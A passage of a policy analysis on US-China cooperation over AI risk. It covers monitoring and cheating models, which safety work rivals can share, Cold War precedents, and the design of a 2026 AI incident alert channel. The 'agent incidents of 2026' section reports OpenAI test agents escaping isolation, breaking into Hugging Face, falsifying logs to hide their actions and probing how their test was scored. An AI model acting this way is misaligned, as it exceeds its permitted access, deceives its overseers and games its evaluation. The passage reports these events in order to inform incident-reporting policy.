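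China, which is behind, has a similar worry, because a limit that held everyone at their current level would keep it in second place. American AI companies have called for slower development, but Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports that China is less keen on pacing development jointly because others could use it to hamper Chinese AI.

For the leader, R depends on how much a rival learns from contact. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an AI race in which a follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. Gan derives that share from assumptions about the follower's lag and how fast it could catch up, not from measurement. But a leader who believed the share was anywhere near that high would see technical contact as a serious threat to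 its lead.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "geopolitical safety prisoner's dilemma", in which each country cuts back on checking its AI systems to keep its relative position. It proposes that democracies form a coalition, without negotiating with the rival, and open their markets only to AI services that meet verifiable safety standards. This could push Chinese exporters to make their products safer without Beijing's agreement, but would have much less influence on systems China uses only at home.

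R can also be close to zero. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of an artificial superintelligence, and joint safety research might succeed even if other initiatives fail. If American engineers helped a Chinese lab keep a shutdown switch working, China would avoid a disaster but gain little else.

Unlike a switch, many safety methods also improve a model's performance. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to give more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Bucknall and colleagues cite this technique as one that improves both safety and performance. It makes a chatbot less likely to give harmful answers and also makes it a much better product. A country that taught its rival such a method would make the rival stronger as well as safer.

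### Cheating and the price of monitoring

Cheating can defeat an agreement even when neither side minds helping the other. Suppose, with the same illustrative numbers and R at zero, that a country gets 7 of its 10 points of risk reduction from its rival's compliance and 3 from its own. Complying still subtracts 5 points. The table shows what the country gains.

| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
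|---|---|---|
| This country complies | 10 − 5 = 5 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| This country cheats | 7 | 0 |

Each side does better by cheating, whatever its rival does, because it gets 7 instead of 5 if the rival cooperates and 0 instead of −2 if the rival cheats. So both cheat and get 0, although each would have got 5 if both had cooperated.

Repeated interaction can sustain cooperation if the two sides can detect cheating. Suppose there are two rounds, and a country that cheats in the first loses the second round's cooperation if its rival finds out. It gains 2 now and risks losing 5 later, so it does better by cooperating once the chance of detection exceeds 40%. Monitoring that good is worthwhile only if the burden on each country is smaller than the gains it protects.

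Gan applies similar reasoning to a much larger agreement, a pause in frontier development by both countries. Each country has to watch the other closely enough to discourage secret work, and the pause can hold only while both consider this monitoring worthwhile. Even then, racing remains a stable outcome, since neither country wants to be the only one that stops.

The problem gets harder over time because computing power, Gan assumes, doubles every six months even during the pause. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start would need 12 months to catch the halted leader, while one that resumed after two years would need only 5.7 months. The leader would then have less time to respond, so it would have to spend more on closer monitoring. With Gan's numbers, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the limit moves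 to about 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement never works. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring from the start.

These dates are not forecasts. Gan calls the calibration illustrative, took several of its inputs from a published scenario, and assumed what each country would gain. The direction of the effect is more believable, since faster hardware shortens the time a country needs to cheat. Gan's monitoring cost counts resources but not the damage to security from letting in a rival's inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, consider the reason arms control is rare. Including that damage would make the date earlier.

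The tools for such monitoring are also incomplete. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists unsolved technical problems that make it harder for countries to show each other that their AI systems comply with an agreement. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests a more modest start, in which each country tells the other where its major AI data centres are and how capable its unreleased systems have become. That would help each judge how close its rival was to something dangerous, but it would also give each a list of targets and information about its rival's progress, so R would not be zero.

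Smaller measures may not need monitoring. Lonergan distinguishes arms control from confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate. She puts the AI dialogue and the incident channel in the second group, since they limit neither country's AI and include no means of verification or enforcement. A government that kept quiet about an incident would disappoint its partner, but it would not gain a better model by doing so. Step 5 therefore matters much more for a pause than for an alert line.

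### Agreement without cooperation, and the reverse

Nuclear security shows that rivals can agree about a danger and still stop working on it together. China and the United States jointly opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing about ten years ago. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026. Presumably both governments still wanted to keep nuclear material from terrorists, but either being seen to cooperate had become politically riskier or they gave the issue lower priority.

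Cooperation can also begin without a shared fear, when two countries want the same meetings for different reasons. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that after the political opening of the early 1970s, China was a latecomer to nuclear science and eager to learn. The United States was far ahead and wanted to resume a collaboration that the Communist revolution of 1949 had interrupted.

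Labels on AI-generated content could work the same way. Chinese authorities value them partly because they help trace who made a post, while Americans mostly want to recognise fakes and fraud. The two countries could adopt one technical format without agreeing on its purpose. But the arrangement would last only while the format served both purposes. If Beijing wanted the hidden label to identify the user, American companies would have good reason to drop it.

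### What rivals can share safely

Bucknall and colleagues give the most detailed analysis cited here of which kinds of technical safety work rivals could share without passing on capabilities or secrets. The paper's 22 contributors include Yoshua Bengio and Saad Siddiqui. Siddiqui also co-led the comparison of US and Chinese documents, so the two studies are not fully independent.

They first give four reasons why rivals cooperate on strategic technology. Some risks are too large or too international for one country to handle alone. For example, the United States and China agreed in 2024 to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency together. The country ahead in a technology may give its rivals a safety device because it also benefits when they use it. Rivals may want to reduce uncertainty, as in the Open Skies Treaty, which lets member countries photograph each other's territory from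 unarmed aircraft. Finally, rivals may share costs, as in the international fusion project ITER.

Against these reasons they set four risks of working with a rival on AI safety:

- The work advances the most capable AI systems everywhere.
- It helps the rival more than oneself.
- It exposes other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a power grid.
- It gives the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

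They then rated four areas of work against each risk.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
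| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude only that protocols and verification are easier areas than the other two, but their ratings also imply an order within each pair.

Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a rule about who should report one to whom. They mostly record what both sides already know, so there is little to leak. The main danger is that a country shapes a standard to favor its own companies.

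Verification here means methods for checking a claim, such as a company's claim that it used no more than a stated amount of computing power to train a model. The two sides can limit the check to facts they have agreed to reveal. The Open Skies Treaty did this by allowing only certified sensors with a fixed resolution. A rival that helped design the method might leave itself a way to fake compliance, so the study suggests developing it in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. American and Soviet scientists did similar joint work during the Cold War, when they collaborated on checking nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment.

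Evaluations are riskier to share because a good test gets the best performance out of a model. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks. Sharing a technique like that for testing would also give the other side a way to make its models more useful. Tests for weapons or hacking can also contain specialist knowledge that a government would rather keep secret. Tests for false or biased answers are much less risky to share.

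Shared infrastructure includes software and computing power. A common research cluster could save money and let each side see what the other was running on it, but the same chips could be used to train a dangerous model. Simple testing software is safer to share, and governments already publish some.

The ratings are expert judgments, and nearly all the contributors work at British, American or other Western institutions. A Chinese team might rate verification as riskier, since inspectors in a data centre would see which chips China had managed to buy or make. The low rating also applies only to research on verification methods, and using those methods in a rival's data centre would expose much more.

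The study also deliberately left out the benefits, so it estimates R in the decision rule but not Δp. Protocols may be the safest thing to share partly because sharing them changes the least. A common definition of an incident does not prevent incidents by itself, so its value depends on what the two governments do with it.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, suggesting that Washington might do better to avoid technical cooperation and discuss topics such as risk management protocols or incident reporting. Two RAND researchers contributed to Bucknall's study, so the agreement is slightly weaker evidence. Outside government, though, technical cooperation is already common. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country, although most American safety papers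 have no foreign co-author.

### Three Cold War precedents

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on several dangers while preparing for war with each other. The three cases below all succeeded, so they can show that rivals are able to cooperate but not how often they do.

In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line for emergencies. A column in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) describes a written system, with teleprinters, a cable and a backup radio link. The hotline does very well under the decision rule because even a tiny reduction in the probability of nuclear war was worth a great deal, the equipment cost little, and neither side learned anything about the other's weapons. The same reasons apply to AI, and some American politicians want to copy the model directly. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026)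 reports that Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a secure channel based on it.

The hotline relied on leaders having knowledge and time that they may not have in an AI incident. A Soviet leader would probably know whether he had ordered a missile launch. But private companies run the leading American AI systems, and the US government might first learn from China that an agent had escaped and entered a Chinese network. Jiang also warns that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. If that happened, a carefully translated message would arrive too late. Even a timely message might not be believed, because an attacker could also claim that its system had malfunctioned.

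American and Soviet warships had spent years shadowing and harassing each other, with several collisions, before the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in 1972. It required each side's captains to keep clear of the other's formations, use agreed signals, and not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missiles at the other's ships. The two navies met every year to discuss complaints, and neither had to give up any ships.

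The useful idea for AI is to regulate conduct without limiting capability. Jiang's proposed ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems would do this by prohibiting a specific use of AI, however capable each country's systems become. R would be small, as it was for the navies.

Step 5 is much weaker for AI than it was at sea. A captain could identify the destroyer in front of him by its flag and report what it did. Investigators may need weeks to work out who sent an AI agent into a computer network, if they ever do. Spying also complicates the rule, because an intrusion to collect information can look exactly like preparation for an attack. Both countries' intelligence services enter foreign networks, and neither government is likely to give the other a list of its operations to help it tell spying from attack preparation.

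**Sharing nuclear locks.** Permissive action links are devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for them with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 article by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, say this was possible because both countries saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Steps 4 and 5 were easy because locks on Soviet weapons made Americans safer even if the Soviet Union promised nothing in return.

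RAND also concludes that experts who already know each other can make such cooperation possible later. This should apply to AI as well, so contacts between scientists are valuable even in years when they produce no results that governments could announce.

The lock is a poor model for most AI safety work. It made a bomb harder to misuse without making it more powerful, whereas training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more capable. Bucknall and colleagues think a country could share a technique that reliably stopped a system from copying or improving itself without approval, provided the technique gave away no secrets. No such technique exists yet. The nearest equivalents are procedures, such as TC260's steps for retiring an agent. Those steps are already available in English, so American companies can use them without waiting for the two governments to agree.

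## The 2026 dialogue and how an incident alert channel would work

The newest joint measure the two governments have put in writing is a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. It does well under the decision rule for joint measures because it costs little, and one government can warn the other about a runaway agent without revealing how to build a better one. But so far they have agreed only that the channel should exist. Whether it could calm a crisis depends on details they have not published.

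### What the two governments agreed

The AI dialogue began inside trade talks. US and Chinese economic officials met in New York shortly before Xi's state visit in September 2026 and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the two sides held their first AI dialogue during this eighth round of trade consultations. 聯合新聞網 names He Lifeng and Bessent as the joint chairs.

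After the summit, each government published its own account of what Trump and Xi had agreed. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. The Chinese version came out the next day as the seventh of eight points in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages, which are a few lines long.

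| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The US and Chinese texts match closely except in the name. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use its term, "super intelligence". Trump wrote after the talks that Xi "seemed to like" it. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this, according to Mint, and kept writing "AI".

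The dispute is harmless as long as everyone knows that Trump's "SI" means ordinary AI. It could cause trouble if an official had to decide quickly whether an agent far short of what researchers call superintelligence had caused an "SI incident". A one-sentence definition in the channel's working rules would prevent that.

Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had also agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). That commitment is not among the eight points, so it is weaker evidence of a shared position than the dialogue and the channel.

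The Chinese text also mentions a separate plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If an AI agent were found in a military network, either the military channel or the AI incident channel might seem appropriate, and the published texts do not specify which to use.

They leave much else open. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked in comments to AFP whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and "who sits at each end". Nearly eight weeks after the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

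### The November round

The next round of the dialogue may not have taken place. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, which he called a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). 聯合新聞網 then reported that the two sides had formally confirmed a meeting on 27 November, but it cited no official or document for the date, and no other outlet is known to have given it. That was also the day after Thanksgiving, an awkward time for an American delegation.

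Abiri's opinion article on the Chinese news site Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), came out on 24 November and still described the next dialogue as set for November. This suggests the round had not happened by then, though Abiri may only have been repeating the September wording. By 4 December, no news report of a meeting between the two teams had appeared.

The round is therefore unconfirmed. Officials could have met without publicity, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. VOA had reported before the Shenzhen summit that the round would likely take place around or during it. The leaders' next opportunity to discuss AI is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump says Xi will attend.

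Specialists had hoped for modest results from November. At a Brookings event in early October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested a regular, structured dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Kyle Chan thought both were feasible, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, was less hopeful. VOA reports that he thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

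### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents and had meant to keep them isolated. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the agents tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs, which record what happens on a computer. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, investigated the break-in and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

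The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI therefore could not have sent a warning through an alert channel until a week after the intrusion ended.

Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia is an American ally, so it was easy to believe that the breach was an accident.

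The same event would look different if it happened between the United States and China. Suppose Chinese engineers found hundreds of an American company's AI agents working together inside a hospital network and altering the records of their actions. The engineers would have reason to suspect espionage, because intelligence services also enter networks without permission and hide what they did. They could not see the test the agents were trying to pass, and China's minister of state security has already named American models as a cyber threat. Americans who found Chinese agents in a similar network would have comparable reasons for suspicion.

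Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called an AI hotline "a step in the right direction" for such cases, according to The Straits Times. The incidents of 2026 have made it harder for a government to prove that it is not attacking, because real attackers now have a plausible excuse. A government that sent AI agents into a rival's power grid could claim that a laboratory test had gone wrong.

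### Detection and reporting inside each country

A government can't warn its rival about an incident it doesn't know about, so the process has to start with the company that runs the agent. In the United States, the companies that signed the White House accord are now setting up the monitoring this requires. On 3 December, Trump's AI task force met their representatives to agree on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

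By the end of 2026 the companies are to form internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they will check that their models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". They have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards. Such monitoring might have caught the July agents earlier, but it remains voluntary.

China's government has gone further on paper, with its May 2026 policy on agents and the mandatory safety standard now in draft. Outsiders have a harder time judging how well Chinese companies monitor their agents in practice, because those companies have published no account of an incident as detailed as OpenAI's.

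Neither country has a good solution for open-weight models. Someone can download one, turn it into an agent and run it on rented servers without the model's developer seeing any of it. The victim or the server company would probably be the first to notice an incident.

The company must then tell its government. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The closest American rules are state laws, which usually give companies 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York. Both deadlines are far too long for a crisis between nuclear powers.

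The state laws also direct reports to state officials, while Bessent leads the talks with Beijing from the Treasury. If an American AI agent quietly entered a Chinese data portal without hurting anyone, the company might have no legal duty to tell any American authority.

Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) that federal cooperation with China might be slow and that California could go first, building trust and a legal framework for others to adopt. His remarks appear in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which also suggests an agenda for the November dialogue. California cannot negotiate a crisis line with Beijing, but Congress could copy the state's reporting rule and shorten the deadline.

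China's Cybersecurity Law already requires Chinese companies to report network security incidents. That duty mainly concerns a company's own networks, so it may not cover a developer whose agent has strayed into someone else's. China's main AI regulator, the CAC, is a national body, which is an advantage. But the CAC does not lead the dialogue, and the two governments have not explained how a report would get from the CAC to He Lifeng's team.

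### Which incidents would count

Once a government knows about an incident, it has to decide whether to tell the other side. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Chan expects the governments to concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system mistakenly attacking a hospital's computers and forcing the hospital to close. The table applies these two triggers to four possible events, some taken from Stephen Wu's question about what an incident is.

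| Event | Unauthorised access by an agent | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reads files on a foreign data portal and damages nothing | Yes | No |
| An agent's intrusion shuts down a foreign hospital | Yes | Yes |
| AI trading programs set off a market crash | No | Yes |
| Human spies steal an unreleased model | No | Not immediately |

Chan's trigger would keep the line free for emergencies and limit what each country has to disclose. Its weakness is that nobody knows the damage in the first hours, when a misunderstanding is most likely. Triolo's trigger would work as soon as someone found the agent. But it could produce many messages as agents become common, and each would reveal to a rival that an American or Chinese company had lost track of its system.

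The two triggers could work together. Technical staff could exchange short notices about any confirmed intrusion by an agent and escalate only serious cases. This fits what Melanie Sisson told VOA, that communication should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

Sisson also distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A channel could carry warnings about both, since a government might learn that criminals on its territory were using AI against the other country. The distinction is less useful as a threshold for using the channel, because the victim often can't tell at first which has happened.

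Each country has a classification to build on. China's Framework 2.0 grades AI systems from "low" to "extremely serious" risk, and California's law defines several types of critical safety incident. But the Chinese grades apply to a system and its use, so they describe how dangerous an agent might be, not what it has just done. California's categories do describe events, but they depend heavily on death, injury or a higher risk of catastrophe.

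The first item on Yuyuan Tantian's agenda is for the two sides to agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. People involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The agenda is therefore a reasonable guide to what Beijing was willing to discuss, though it is not a formal Chinese proposal.

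Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent mentioned similar topics: AI agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. An incident channel would work well for uncontrollable agents. The spread of weapons capabilities usually develops over months, so the regular dialogue suits it better, unless one government learns that someone is preparing an attack.

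### What the message would contain

Bessent and He are the wrong people to take an urgent overnight call about server addresses. Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. CAISI would be an obvious choice in the United States, as would the national computer emergency centre, CNCERT-CC, in China. Both have the technical knowledge, but there is no public sign that either has been given the role or that its staff could reach a national leader quickly.

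A useful first message could be short. It would identify the model and its operator, and include when the operator lost track of the model, which systems it was known to have entered, and whether it was still running. The receiver's engineers could act on this at once, without needing the model's parameters, its training methods or the design of the test.

Even so, the message would expose a company's failure to a foreign government. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense but would last only if both sides protected sensitive information. If American officials used a Chinese report to justify new sanctions, or Chinese officials passed an American one to Alibaba, the next report would contain much less information.

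Yuyuan Tantian and Chan disagree about how formal the exchange should be at the start. Yuyuan Tantian warns against relying on a verbal promise. It wants rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly and with what information, and on what happens if a side fails to report. It argues that nobody can learn how the risks develop without a record of cases, and that building this record requires notification.

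Chan would begin with what he calls "selective sharing", according to China Daily. The two sides would exchange limited information about incidents that worry them, including those already public, and expand the arrangement over time. They could start immediately by jointly reviewing the published reports on the Hugging Face intrusion.

Chan's approach is easier to start and would produce a record of cases, but a voluntary arrangement works worst when an incident is embarrassing. Yuyuan Tantian's rules address that problem but would be hard to enforce, because neither government can fine the other, and suspending the channel as a punishment would remove it just when trust was low. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said at the same event that arms control was the wrong model for now. He preferred standards, principles and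 guidelines, partly because negotiators lack the data needed for anything stricter.

The last item on Yuyuan Tantian's agenda is wider participation, so that other countries' views are heard. More participants would make the channel slower to negotiate, but the Australian case shows why other countries care. Under a bilateral arrangement, an American or Chinese agent could break into a third country's systems, and no one would have to tell that country's government.

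### Whether the receiver should believe it

Suppose China finds an American company's AI agents inside a power company's computers. Chinese analysts think there is a 30% chance of a deliberate attack and a 70% chance of an accident. Washington then sends a message calling it an accident. The more likely an attacker would be to send the same message, the less it should reassure them.

Imagine 100 such intrusions, 30 of them attacks and 70 accidents. An honest government sends the message 90% of the time, missing some cases because it doesn't find out soon enough. An attacker sends it 60% of the time to buy time. The Chinese would then receive 63 true messages and 18 false ones. The chance that a message comes from an attacker is

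18 / (18 + 63) ≈ 22%

The message lowers the estimate only from 30% to about 22%, which would hardly persuade a general to stand down. If attackers sent it only 10% of the time, there would be 3 false messages and the same 63 true ones, and the estimate would fall to 3 / 66, or about 5%. The wording and equipment are the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from attackers being less willing to lie.

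These numbers are illustrative, and the result also depends on the starting estimate. During a military standoff over Taiwan, Chinese analysts might start at 70%. The message would then lower their estimate to about 61% if attackers usually lied, and to about 21% if they rarely did. The channel could therefore fail in a crisis even if it works well in a quiet year.

Silence also affects the estimate. If attackers send the message 60% of the time, 19 of the 100 intrusions bring no message, and 12 of those are attacks, so silence raises the estimated chance of an attack to about 63%. If attackers rarely lie, it rises to about 79%. Silence therefore looks more suspicious as the channel becomes more trustworthy. In July this would have been dangerous, because OpenAI did not yet know what its agents had done and Washington could have been silent without hiding anything. Both countries therefore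 need quick domestic reporting before they rely heavily on the channel.

Attackers will lie less if they lose more by lying than an honest sender loses by telling the truth. An ordinary phone call is equally easy for both, so it doesn't discourage lying. A message with details that the receiver can check works much better. An honest government loses little by listing every system the agents entered, apart from some embarrassment. An attacker who gave a complete list would help the victim shut the operation down, and one who left something out would risk the victim finding it.

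An omission would not prove bad faith, however. After agents have falsified logs, even their developer may not know everywhere they have been.

Stopping the agents is probably the most convincing evidence. If the sender promises that all activity will end within an hour, the victim can check its own network to see whether it does. An attacker could keep that promise only by giving up the attack, or at least pausing it. A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is also persuasive, because an attacker would lose the advantage of surprise by sending it.

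Outside investigators could help later on. METR and Redwood Research, another American group, published reports on the July intrusion in late August. A six-week wait is too long to prevent retaliation, but an investigation would make a lie more likely to come out. Beijing might not trust American investigators given access by the developer, and the two governments have not yet agreed on an examiner they would both accept.

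A record of honest messages would also discourage lying. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". If the two technical teams had exchanged a dozen notices about small incidents that all proved accurate, a lie would put their reputation for honesty at risk. This is another reason to prefer a low threshold for routine notices. But reputation would give the least protection against a government about to start a war, the most dangerous attacker, because it would care little whether its rival believed its next message.

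A government can also send a false message in good faith. A company might tell Washington or Beijing that its agent had malfunctioned when an employee had deliberately sent it out. Each country would therefore need rules requiring companies to report promptly, and the power to inspect their records and punish false reports.

### After the alert

The two governments have not published a procedure for responding to an alert. The company responsible would have to stop its agents, as OpenAI did by itself in July once it had traced them. If a copy of an agent was running on computers outside the company's control, the company's government would need help from the computers' owners, who might be in a third country.

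The receiver has the harder decision. Its engineers would want to block the agents immediately, which harms no one else. Its intelligence service or armed forces might want to strike back at the computers the agents came from. The two governments could agree to postpone retaliation for a fixed number of hours if the intrusion stopped and the sender supplied the promised details. Requiring these visible results would make the delay less useful to an attacker who only wanted time. A delay would be much riskier if the agents had entered nuclear command systems, because a few hours might look like a chance to disarm the victim. That risk is a good reason to involve the leaders early, as Sisson recommends.

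A clear message from a trained team would still be better than the present situation, in which a frightened government might have to rely on a company's press release. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the two countries could start even more modestly, with a conversation about how each sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. He called this the "low-hanging fruit". Abiri argues in Caixin that incident notification helps only after something has gone wrong, and that the two governments should next discuss what developers have to do before they release a powerful system.

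## Human control of weapons, exchange of testing methods, and misuse by third parties

Three other measures would apply before an incident: keeping people in charge of military decisions, exchanging methods for testing models before release, and working together against criminals and terrorists who use AI. The two governments have not agreed on the details of any of them. The evidence on human control is one written sentence from 2024 and a television interview from 2026. Bessent has said he expects an exchange of testing methods, and Wang Yi has said the leaders agreed to prevent misuse.

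### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", wording that does not rule out any particular weapon. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary also included the point about nuclear weapons.

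Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before (The White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He saw no imminent risk that anyone would give AI control of nuclear weapons. He was more concerned that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might not be able to agree on anything in this area, and he called the statement a place to start. A reporter said China had recently refused to sign a document from a meeting in Seoul that opposed AI in nuclear launches, and asked whether Beijing had changed its mind. Sullivan replied only that the two sides now had an agreement that they had not had at their summit a year earlier.

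The statement addresses the worst possible loss of control, a nuclear war that no person chose to start. The governments exchange no information beyond the statement itself, so neither learns anything about the other's forces. Under the decision rule, even a very small reduction in the risk of nuclear war justifies a measure with so little downside. The reduction is probably very small, though, because according to Sullivan neither country was about to do what they both ruled out.

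Biden and Xi's Lima statement also does not cover the information behind a decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose an AI system that watches for missile launches reports an attack with 95% confidence, and a president has ten minutes to respond. The president still decides, so the country has kept to the statement, but the decision depends almost entirely on the system's report. The Biden administration's own rule, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, was broader because it kept a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as those critical to carrying it out.

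Sullivan said he had no assurance that Trump would carry the agreement forward. Trump had a good opportunity to repeat it two years later in Shenzhen, when he, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a short four-point declaration. Its last point reaffirmed that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the text did not mention AI (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The presidents set no date for the dialogue, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

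### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. Bessent described it on CNBC on 20 November, the day after the meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him at length. The official Chinese account is in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

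| Account | What people should control | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Written by the White House and echoed in China's summary |
| Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Military decisions, and "major military actions" in particular | Spoken in an interview |
| Shenzhen, according to Xinhua | AI in general | Written, as something Xi called for |

Xinhua reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The report does not mention military AI or present Xi's statement as an agreement. Elsewhere, it says the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship. The report therefore distinguishes between what both leaders had accepted and what Xi had proposed, and it puts AI in the second group.

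Xi's words were not new either. At the White House on 24 September, he had already urged Trump to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The phrase matches TC260's general principle for AI, which covers chatbots and power grids as well as missiles, so Xi's use of it does not confirm what Bessent said about military operations.

The two accounts don't contradict each other, since the presidents could have discussed weapons without Beijing publicising it. But Trump's remarks suggest that the conversation was quite general. He told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least some minimum limits and had not discussed definitions. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

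No official text of a military understanding has appeared. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. The Lima commitment remains the only bilateral one on military AI that both governments have put in writing.

### "Major action" and "involved"

Bessent's statements set different limits on military AI. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", which would include small ones. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later in the interview, he said that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. Under the last version, a general could approve an attack and then let AI choose every target.

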